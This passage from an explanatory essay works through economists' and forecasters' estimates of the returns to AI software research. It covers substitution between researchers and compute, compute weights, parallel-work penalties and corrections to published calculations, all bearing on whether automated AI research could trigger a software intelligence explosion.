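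ln(K/N) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

The ratio of wages to the price of compute rose sharply over these years, and compute per employee rose even faster. The estimate of σ is therefore well above 1, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Accounting for uncertainty in the data, by adding random noise to each variable in repeated simulations, raises the standard error to 0.66.

Their alternative version replaces total operations with the number of near-frontier experiments, K/T, where T is training compute. An experiment now costs the price of an operation multiplied by an amount that grows with T. Substituting both into the first equation and rearranging gives:

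ln(K/N) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) · ln(T)

This version gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the simulated noise. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same history supports both results because one version prices compute by the operation and the other by the near-frontier experiment. Operations became cheaper, but training runs grew faster than the price of an operation fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's salary. In both versions, wages took a shrinking share of the budget. If compute was getting cheaper, companies were moving their money towards the cheaper input, as they would if it could replace labour. If experiments were getting more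 expensive, companies kept paying for them anyway, which suggests that the experiments were essential.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods. The brackets give the standard error, followed by the error from the simulations where they calculated it, which can be larger or smaller than the standard error.

| Data or method | σ, total operations | σ, near-frontier experiments |
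|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

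For the last row, Whitfill and Wu used local pay for skilled workers to isolate the effect of researchers' wages on compute per researcher. If researchers become better at using compute, companies may both raise their pay and give them more compute, and the extra compute would look like a response to higher wages. Local pay affects what a laboratory must offer but shouldn't otherwise affect how much compute it gives each researcher.

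They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimates in the total-operations column are less stable. From 2020 onwards, the estimate is less than one standard error above 1. With compute prices calculated differently, it falls to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements, though 1 is still within the margin of error. The data consist of 27 observations from four companies.

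The more serious problem with the near-frontier column is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on OpenAI's reported split in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. It also makes K, on the left of the equation, a third of T, on the right. Once the regression controls for T, relative prices can explain only differences in the number of staff. A σ near zero then shows little more than a weak link between staff numbers and relative prices among years with similar training compute.

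When they first posted the analysis online, Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the near-frontier version. They argued that if total operations were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate. They acknowledged that this argument is far from conclusive, because adding a variable can make a wrong model worse. The published paper doesn't choose between the versions, and notes that the data for total operations are better.

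### Objections and replies

One of several readers who challenged the first version noted that adding up the training runs of publicly known models badly understates the compute companies use. By this method, OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The reader added that $3 billion of training compute would have paid for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, and suspected that much of it was used for experiments. Whitfill and Wu replied that the error doesn't bias σ as long as it is unrelated to the ratio of wages to compute prices. For example, if they had recorded a thirtieth of the true amount in every year, the company's constant would absorb the difference. They agreed that the gap should make readers less confident in the estimates. Their reply is correct for a constant error,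 but compute prices have fallen steadily, so any trend in the unrecorded share would be correlated with them.

Another reader doubted that companies choose their inputs as the method assumes. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold. On those guesses, a cost-minimising company with σ near 1 would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. He put the actual ratio at about 0.28, a ninefold discrepancy. Whitfill and Wu replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7. If the reader's guesses about output are right, that cuts the discrepancy to between three- and fourfold. Whitfill and Wu agreed that a fast-growing company may be unable to hire as quickly as it would like, that large buyers of chips may get discounts, and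 that these effects would bias σ if they have changed over the years. They also agreed that σ may not be constant, in which case software progress might accelerate for a while and then stall.

In a related debate over Davidson's model, a critic proposed a thought experiment that counts against very low values of σ, at which labour and near-frontier experiments are close to perfect complements. It involves a company with OpenAI's computers, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If σ were very low, this company would already have more compute than its staff could use, and more would be worthless to it. Davidson agreed that this is implausible, since even slow researchers could run larger tests or let computers search automatically through many designs, but he did not think the thought experiment ruled the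 model out.

Whitfill and Wu also conceded that better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs, which their total-operations estimate doesn't account for. Their near-frontier estimate avoids this problem, because an algorithm that reduces the compute needed for an experiment and for the frontier run by the same proportion doesn't change the ratio between them.

The broadest objection is that Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as interchangeable. A reader asked whether faster or more capable researchers might be able to replace compute even if a larger number of ordinary ones could not, and Whitfill and Wu agreed that their analysis leaves this out. Everyone in the data thinks at human speed, so the estimates provide almost no evidence about how well speed can replace compute.

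## From growth rates to an estimate of the returns to research

A forecaster who has growth rates for software, labour and compute still needs the compute weight, p, to turn them into an estimate of r. Under steady growth, the quantities satisfy one equation:

r = g(A) / (p · g(K) + (1 − p) · g(N))

The equation has two unknowns, r and p. To measure p from history, a forecaster would want some years in which compute grew quickly while staff numbers stayed flat, and others in which the reverse happened. But the leading laboratories have increased both quickly at the same time, so any value of p fits the record if r is adjusted to match. Hardware and software have also improved together. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests that better hardware lets people explore more complex ideas, some of which then make software more efficient. If so, some past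 software gains would have come more slowly, or not at all, on a fixed stock of hardware.

### Setting the compute weight

Forecasters therefore set p from other evidence. The table applies each of their choices to the same growth rates, Ho and Whitfill's for OpenAI, which are 1.1 log points a year for software, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. Software progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips only if the number in the last column exceeds 1.

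| p | Basis | r | (1 − p) · r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | Researchers 40% slower with a tenth of the compute | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | Researchers 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | Davidson and Houlden's assumption | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.59 | OpenAI's research compute and salaries in 2024 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | Ho and Whitfill's central value | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | OpenAI's research budget, defined more broadly | 0.93 | 0.23 |
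| 1.00 | Compute as the only input | 0.85 | 0 |

The choice of p barely changes r, because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates. But it greatly changes the last column, because p also determines how much research slows when compute stops growing. With these growth rates, acceleration requires p below about 0.16.

Ho and Whitfill estimate p from budgets. A company that minimises its costs divides its research budget so that the last dollar spent on compute adds as much to research as the last dollar spent on staff. Under the Cobb-Douglas form, the fraction it spends on compute equals p, so p can be calculated from its accounts. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which gives 0.59. Ho and Whitfill then exclude non-research staff, add share-based pay and include a broader set of research costs, which gives about 0.75. Their central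 value is the average of the two estimates.

The same form implies that compute's share of the budget stays constant, but given Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, it probably doesn't. If compute spending grows 3.7-fold in a year and staff 2.3-fold, compute's share rises from 59% to 70% unless average pay rises by about 60%. If the share does rise, either OpenAI isn't minimising its costs in the way the method requires, or p is changing. We can't tell which from the share in a single year's accounts.

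Another approach is to ask researchers how much having less compute would slow them down. Greenblatt, drawing on some poll questions and his own guesses, thought that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. He set p at 0.4, since 10 to the power 0.4 is about 2.5. In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden cite interviews conducted for *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, in which researchers expected to be "40% slower" with a tenth of the compute. That would make p only 0.22. But if "40% slower" was meant as 40% of the original pace, it is the same as 2.5 times slower, so the two estimates may differ only in wording.

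The surveys and the budgets may also agree more closely than they appear to. Greenblatt applied the parallel penalty only to labour, but in the standard model the exponent λ applies to all research input. Cutting compute tenfold therefore slows progress by a factor of 10^(λp). With λ = 0.6, a 2.5-fold slowdown implies p = 0.66, almost exactly Ho and Whitfill's central value.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, set p at 1. They treated experimental compute as the only input to software progress because the assumption is plausible and simplifies the algebra. They studied how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon of AI systems, meaning the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes half the time. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. They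 acknowledge that a software intelligence explosion is impossible in this model whatever the value of r. Their forecasts are therefore not evidence against one.

In an appendix they add labour, and find that halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They took the weights from Ho and Whitfill but gave 0.67 to labour instead of compute. They also put OpenAI's staff growth at 1.6 times a year, well below Ho and Whitfill's 2.3. Using Ho and Whitfill's weights and staff growth moves the answer slightly closer to 50%, so the mix-up doesn't weaken the conclusion.

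Software growth takes time to catch up with a change in input growth. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of the gap at months. In Jones's equation, the remaining gap closes at a rate of λ · g(E), so if λ is 0.6 and research input grows by 1.3 log points a year, half the gap closes in about 11 months. A ratio of growth rates is therefore a poor guide to the returns to research in the first year of a hiring boom, but a reasonable one after a few years.

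All of these methods treat p as a constant, but p rises as labour becomes more plentiful if labour replaces compute less easily than the Cobb-Douglas form allows. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) considers a formula in which unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, because experiments would hold it back. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.83. If labour and compute start with equal weight in such a formula, a 900-fold increase in labour reduces the weight on labour from 0.5 to 0.2. A value of p that describes OpenAI's 2024 budget well could therefore be badly wrong for an automated laboratory.

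### Greenblatt's calculation and its correction

Greenblatt's estimate of January 2025 is worth working through because his first attempt contained an instructive mistake. He estimated that each year language-model software was improving by a factor of 3 to 4 (he used 3.5), hardware was growing fourfold, and labour was growing 1.6-fold after adjustments for quality and the parallel penalty.

He began with yearly multiples instead of growth rates. Research input rose by a factor of 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or 2.31, while software rose by a factor of 3.5, 1.52 times as much. He multiplied 1.52 by 2^0.6, the effect of doubling labour alone, and got 2.3. Since this is more than 2, he concluded that doubling the labour would more than double software progress, which pointed towards an explosion.

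A reader objected that the verdict depended on the arbitrary decision to double labour. If labour quadruples instead, the same method gives 1.52 × 4^0.6, or 3.5, which is less than 4, and the verdict is reversed. The figure of 1.52 also depends on the choice of a year as the period. Over two years it would be 2.3. A ratio of growth rates avoids both problems:

1. Research input grows by 0.4 × 1.39 + 0.6 × 0.47 = 0.84 log points a year.
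2. Software grows by 1.25 log points a year, the natural logarithm of 3.5.
3. Therefore r = 1.25 / 0.84 = 1.5.
4. With compute held fixed, the relevant value is 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9.

Greenblatt accepted the correction. The result is just below the threshold, and small changes in the inputs can move it by more than its distance from the threshold. If software improves fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the result rises to 0.99. If it improves threefold, the result falls to 0.79. If researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 3 times slower instead of 2.5 times, p is 0.48 and the result is 0.72. If labour grows twofold a year and the parallel penalty is left out, the result is 0.77, which is the appropriate value if AI adds more workers rather than faster ones.

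A larger uncertainty is how to convert Greenblatt's 3.5, which measures training efficiency, into research labour. He first guessed that doubling training efficiency would multiply the labour from a given amount of compute by 2^1.1, slightly more than 2. After an exchange with Davidson, he thought the factor was closer to 4. The first guess raises the fixed-compute value from 0.9 to 0.99, and the second raises it to 1.8. No one in the exchange had measured this conversion at a laboratory.

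### Ho and Whitfill's calculation

Ho and Whitfill's inputs for OpenAI give a less favourable result. With p at two-thirds, research input grows by 1.15 log points a year. Dividing software growth of 1.1 by that rate gives r = 0.96, and multiplying by the labour weight of one-third gives 0.32. At that value, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow sharply.

Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for software (1.1) and compute (1.3) are close to Greenblatt's (1.25 and 1.39). They differ more on labour growth and on p. Using Greenblatt's p of 0.4 doubles Ho and Whitfill's fixed-compute value to 0.64. Also replacing their labour growth of 0.85 with his 0.47 raises it to 0.82. The differences in software and compute growth account for the remaining gap to Greenblatt's 0.9.

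As in the earlier example with equal weights, counting only near-frontier experiments takes the result across the threshold. If their number has stayed constant, research input grows by only one-third of 0.85, or 0.28, and r rises to 3.9. Multiplying by one-third gives 1.29. The compute weight has dropped out of the calculation:

(1 − p) · g(A) / ((1 − p) · g(N)) = g(A) / g(N) = 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.29

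This happens because the past now resembles the future scenario. If researchers achieved their past gains without any increase in useful experiments, holding experiments constant in the future removes nothing that contributed to those gains. The figure of 0.32 is instead based on the assumption that rapidly growing compute contributed much of the past progress and that this contribution then stops.

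A little growth in useful compute is enough to undo the result. With p at two-thirds, the fixed-compute value falls back to 1 if the number of near-frontier experiments has grown by 0.125 log points a year, or about 13%. Nobody has counted these experiments accurately enough to exclude growth of that size.

### Estimates from chess, computer vision and language models

The best data on software progress come from the chess program Stockfish. Each time its developers add an improvement, they estimate how many points it gains on the Elo scale, which rates the strength of players. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used the known effect of extra computing time on Stockfish's rating to convert these points into equivalent computing power. They compared the resulting detailed history of efficiency with the number of tests the developers had run, and estimated r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This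 is only about one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the true value could be above it.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years: computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) and linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under fixed constraints). For each, they started with a wide range of possible exponents and used that rate to narrow it. The median value of r was above 1 in all four cases, though values below 1 remained plausible. One data point per case is not enough to check whether Jones's equation fits, so they give more weight to chess.

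All of these values are high by the standards of other research. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, and its own researchers got 0.25 when they repeated the analysis.

Ho and Whitfill applied the single-number method to counts of published papers. They acknowledge that some earlier fits of this kind gave values of λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. That is hard to believe, but they hope the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either exponent.

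| Estimate | Basis | Central r | Range | Allowance for fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | None |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | None |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language-model papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | None |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | Not given | Separate, reduces it to 0.32 |
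| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | Not given | 1–4 | Partial |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Included |
| Tadepalli | Laboratory staff and four measures of efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | None |

The ranges are not directly comparable. Tadepalli calculated the 95% range for chess from the reported standard error, Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals, and Davidson and Houlden got theirs by dividing and multiplying their median by three. The central values aren't directly comparable either, because of the differences shown in the last column. With Ho and Whitfill's compute weight, the language-model estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and only the top of its range, at 1.07, remains above the threshold.

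### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that a single r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. The tasks complement each other, so a laboratory can't make up for neglecting one by doing more of another. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the research still has to wait for humans to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks, so each gets less. An explosion requires the returns to both to exceed 1.

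The efficiency returns to research are the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research labour, or 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. A doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the minimum twofold gain required for the next round.

For capability, Tadepalli starts from the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 log points a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software. How much research a longer horizon automates depends on how working hours are spread across short and long tasks. On the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. After adjusting for how easily AI's tasks can substitute for human ones, Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45.

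The capability figure is well above 1, but there is little evidence for it. Tadepalli estimates the spread of long tasks from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including tasks as short as one hour would cut the share of remaining work automated by each doubling to about 30% and capability returns to about 1.4. The horizon also comes from software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real research seldom has.

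Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing every input at random from a range. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Efficiency returns did so in 56% and capability returns in 85%, and efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is the share of simulations that produce an explosion, given ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and not the probability of one. The model also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both returns exceed 1.

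That omission raises even the lower efficiency results. Tadepalli's value of 0.80, for example, uses Ho and Whitfill's growth rate for labour and compute combined. Ho and Whitfill would also multiply by the labour weight of one-third, because compute stops growing in the future scenario, and this would give 0.27.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in these simulations for two reasons. Efficiency returns are usually the lower of the two returns and lie close to 1, so small changes in them often determine the outcome. Efficiency progress is also much more uncertain than labour growth. On a logarithmic scale, the simulated values have a standard deviation of 0.40 for efficiency progress and 0.17 for labour growth, so efficiency progress contributes more than five times as much to the variance of the ratio. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency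 progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's central rate of 0.92 combines four estimates, with half the weight on the first and a sixth on each of the others:

- The compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell by 1.17 log points a year, after an adjustment for cheaper hardware.
- The compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard fell by 0.99.
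- The compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by 0.92.
- The part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on the size of the training run was only 0.09.

Leaving out the last of these raises the average to 1.08 and the estimate of efficiency returns to 1.26. Using only the first, which comes closest to what matters for the feedback loop, gives 1.36, but that figure rests on a small number of publicly available models over about a year and a half. Using only the last gives 0.1.

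The simulations understate the disagreement between sources because Tadepalli sets the spread by averaging the uncertainty reported within each source, not by measuring how far apart the sources are. The resulting 95% range for efficiency progress is 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year. The rate of 0.09 is far below that range, even though it has a sixth of the weight in the average.

### Disputed rates of software progress

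Published estimates also go well above the top of Tadepalli's range, about 7.5× a year. An Epoch AI review of the evidence lists estimates of 3× a year by Ho and colleagues in 2024, 6× by a partly different team in 2025, and 20× by Scher. The review's author thinks 10× is most likely, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×.

Some of these estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a chosen level of performance has fallen from one AI model to the next. Often only a handful of models qualify. One such calculation found that the requirement fell by a factor of 30,000 a year. Other estimates come from statistical models that relate performance to compute and release date. These usually assume that every company's software is equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption alone might make one estimate as much as nine times too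 fast.

Whitfill and colleagues instead compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that each log point of training compute added 0.454 log points to the time horizon. The horizon was growing by about 1.2 log points a year, which would take about 2.6 log points of annual growth in effective compute. They subtracted the growth in actual training compute and attributed the remaining 1.27 log points to software, or about 3.5 times a year. Their 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 3.61, or from about 2 to 37 times a year. This method includes improvements made after the main training run, which most of the others largely miss, but it assumes that the leading companies' models respond to compute as those two families do.

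The next table shows what the rate does to the three calculations above if every other input stays the same.

| Software improvement each year | Ho and Whitfill's inputs, compute fixed | Greenblatt's inputs, compute fixed | Tadepalli's efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 3 times | 0.32 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| 6 times | 0.52 | 1.29 | 2.08 |
| 10 times | 0.67 | 1.65 | 2.68 |
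| 20 times | 0.87 | 2.15 | 3.48 |
| 50 times | 1.13 | 2.81 | 4.55 |

According to Epoch AI's review, raising the estimated rate of progress from 3 to 10 times a year should raise estimates of r several-fold. But in log points the rate rises from 1.10 to 2.30, so r only about doubles. This still puts Greenblatt's result well above the threshold, though not Ho and Whitfill's. The review's author also suspects that progress has sped up in recent years. If so, dividing the newest rate by input growth from an earlier period would not give a valid estimate of r.

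The source of the gains may matter more than their speed. Some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. For example, Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of language model. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A company that adopted the Transformer and then only bought more chips would appear to make rapid software progress every year. In the standard calculation, that progress would count as the result of its researchers' work, but the progress would end when the stock of chips stopped growing.

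If half of a measured tenfold annual improvement came from larger training runs, researchers would account for only 1.15 log points of it, and Ho and Whitfill's fixed-compute value would return to 0.33. The true share is unknown. Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments and extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger, so their results may not hold at the scale of current models. Gains from better training data might also be just as large on a fixed stock of chips. The review's author notes that AI systems improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. On balance, he now considers an explosion less likely than he did before examining the evidence, but still possible.

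### Davidson's adjustments

Davidson starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, rather than dividing one recent growth rate by another, and adjusts it for the ways an automated laboratory would differ. The version he published with Houlden has five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
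| Improvements made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment converts training efficiency into useful labour. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a more capable model instead of training the same model with less compute. Davidson and Houlden treat that increase in capability as helping research as much as 2 doublings in the number of AI workers. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. With nothing else changed, using 1.7 would make the final value 1.0, and using 2.5 would make it 1.5.

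The second adjustment covers techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and training a model to reason at length. Davidson guessed that these would multiply r by between 1 and 2. Going from the bottom of that range to the top, with nothing else changed, would raise the final value from 0.8 to 1.7.

The third adjustment allows for experimental compute that no longer grows. Davidson and Houlden keep this reduction small because they think near-frontier experiments matter most, and the number of those hasn't risen. But elsewhere in the paper they give compute half the weight in research. With that weight, cutting r from 4 to 3 implies that useful compute grew only a third as fast as the number of researchers. The starting value implies that the number of vision researchers grew by about 0.66 log points a year, so useful compute would have grown by 0.22. If it had grown by 1.3 instead, roughly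 as OpenAI's compute spending has, this adjustment would reduce r from 4 to 1.3, and the final value would be about 0.5.

The fourth adjustment corrects for gains that depend on scale. Researchers have repeatedly gained access to much larger machines, where nobody had yet looked for the easy improvements. They would lose that advantage on a fixed stock of chips. OpenAI measured progress in image recognition at a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, whereas Epoch AI's method gave 9 months. Davidson and Houlden use the ratio of the two as their correction. It is not known whether the same ratio holds for language models, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the reduction for those models could be much larger.

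For the last adjustment, they assume that software can improve by about ten more factors of ten before it reaches its limits, and that r falls to zero in equal steps as it does. Starting from 1.7, r therefore falls by 0.17 with each factor of ten. They expect about three factors of ten by 2030, which lowers r by 0.5. An earlier version posted online used six factors of ten instead of three, for a reduction of 1.02, which would have left r at about 0.7. Davidson then cut the reduction to about 0.5 because he expected improvements made after the main training run to soften the decline.

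The two increases together multiply the starting value by 2.9, and the three reductions multiply it by 0.3. The increases and reductions nearly cancel, so the final estimate of 1.2 is close to the 1.4 measured in computer vision, although it rests mostly on judgement. Davidson and Houlden's range of 0.4 to 3.6 reflects this reliance on judgement, with about a 60% chance that r exceeds 1.

Because the conversion from capability to labour is so speculative, they also try a version that counts only how efficiently a laboratory can run its AI. Starting again from 1.4, they lower it to about 1, since a gain in training efficiency produces a smaller gain in running efficiency. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques that make a finished model more efficient to run, such as storing its numbers less precisely. They therefore consider r fairly likely to exceed 1 even without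 gains in capability. But they don't repeat the three reductions for fixed compute, fixed hardware and approaching limits, which would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6.

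## More workers compared with faster workers

A laboratory can get more research labour by adding workers or by making each worker faster. Forecasters who separate the two write:

labour = N^λ · v

In this formula, N is the number of workers, v is each worker's speed, and λ is the parallel penalty, which applies only to labour. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of workers increases labour by 52%, while doubling their speed increases it by 100%.

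Speed has no exponent because if everything in a laboratory, including its computers, ran twice as fast, the laboratory would do the same work in half the time. A fast worker can also replace two slow ones by switching between their tasks, but two slow workers can't always replace a fast one, because one may have to wait for the other to finish.

### Why extra workers add less

Some of the penalty comes from duplicated work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with manufacturing. A company that doubles its factories and staff can make at least twice as many goods, because it can duplicate everything it did before. But if two research teams do the same work, they make only one discovery between them, and the second team's result adds almost nothing. *Academia x Industry* (2026) warns that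 separate groups of researchers using AI may likewise rediscover the same innovations. Copies of a single model are especially likely to think alike. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Coordination also takes time. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 20 has 190. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, builds on Brooks's law, which says that communication overhead grows with the square of a team's size. Laboratories reduce this overhead by splitting staff into small teams, but then somebody has to combine the results.

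Finally, some steps have to wait for others. Nobody can analyse an experiment before it has finished. Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* also uses, describes the effect. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, N workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a tenth of the work can't be divided among workers (s = 0.1), ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred are 9.2 times as fast, and adding more can never make the work more than 10 times as fast. Doubling every worker's speed halves the time, whatever the value of s.

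Hiring can have rapidly diminishing returns even if no one duplicates work. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) analysed projects with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success, and compared the cost and expected duration of different schedules. Suppose that one worker needs a year to try an approach and that each approach has a 10% chance of working. A single worker trying them in turn needs ten years on average. Ten workers who always try different approaches need about 1.5 years, so they are 6.5 times as fast. A hundred workers almost always succeed with their first attempts, but those attempts still take a year, so they are only about 1.5 times as fast as ten. These numbers imply a λ of 0.81 for the increase from one worker to ten, and 0.19 for the increase from ten to a hundred.

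### The dispute over λ

Davidson used a λ of 0.7 in his 2023 model of how fast AI might advance as it automates more work. Greenblatt borrowed that value for his January 2025 estimate. Davidson replied that he would now choose about 0.4, although there was little evidence. He added that Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind Epoch AI's estimates of r, seemed to think there was some evidence for values as low as 0.2.

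The table shows what these values imply for researchers of equal skill.

| λ | Labour from doubling headcount | Speed at which 1 researcher matches 1,000 | Speed at which 100 researchers match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 4 times normal | 1.6 times normal |
| 0.4 | 1.32 times | 16 times normal | 2.5 times normal |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 126 times normal | 5 times normal |

Greenblatt found the low values hard to believe. At 0.4, a thousand average researchers at OpenAI would achieve no more than one average researcher working 16 times faster. He thought it very slightly plausible that OpenAI's best researcher, sped up that much, could compete with the whole company, but not that an average one could. At 0.2, an average researcher would need to be only four times faster to match the thousand, which he considered even crazier.

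But forecasting what happens when a large laboratory grows doesn't require a λ that holds down to a single researcher. For a smaller, tenfold change, Greenblatt thought it reasonable that 1,000 researchers might be worth 100 working 2.5 times faster, which implies a λ of 0.4. His median for changes of a realistic size was about 0.55. Later in 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* allowed for crowding in a way roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 staff and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000.

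Greenblatt also suspected that he and Davidson meant different things by λ, and that Davidson's 0.4 included the effect of compute shortages. If headcount grows N-fold and compute doesn't grow, each researcher has fewer chips, and the pace of progress is multiplied by N^(λ(1 − p)) instead of N^λ. With Greenblatt's labour weight (1 − p) of 0.6, a combined exponent of 0.4 implies a λ of 0.67, close to the original 0.7. A thousand researchers would then be equivalent to one working 100 times faster, rather than the 16 times implied by a λ of 0.4, because the compute shortage would slow the faster researcher too.

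λ is easy to confuse with "diminishing returns to parallel labour", a separate parameter in the paper that Davidson and Houlden later published with Forethought. In that paper, λ is 0.6, and the other parameter is 0.3 because it also includes a labour weight of 0.5.

### Evidence for a value

These exchanges offer little published support for the low values of λ. Davidson named a researcher but no study. In the online discussion of *Slow corporations*, Greenblatt used 0.4, which was about the harshest penalty he had heard of. He believed it came from software engineering studies, but he didn't name them. Scherer's analysis is theoretical, and he doesn't estimate λ.

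Economists can't get λ from the long-run growth rates used to estimate r, since those determine only λ/β. They would need to measure progress soon after a sudden change in the number of researchers, before ideas had become much harder to find. Suppose that software improves 3-fold a year and a laboratory doubles its staff overnight. Leaving compute aside, the new pace would be about 3.5-fold a year if λ is 0.2, 4.3-fold if it is 0.4, and 6-fold if it is 0.7. Published estimates of the present pace differ by more than these three figures do, so current measurements are too imprecise to distinguish them.

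Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The experiment would need careful design because a group that gets further also meets harder problems, which could be mistaken for an effect of crowding. In the accompanying paper, he also suggests looking at past improvements to NanoGPT. Separate teams could have found two improvements at the same time if they work independently, but researchers probably had to find them in order if one helps only in combination with the other.

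Such an experiment would measure λ for AI agents, which may coordinate much better or worse than people, so the result might not match the λ that applied to past hiring.

### A laboratory with fewer and slower staff

Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much a laboratory would lose if it had fewer, slower and less able staff. They compare three imaginary companies, measuring compute in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

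| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

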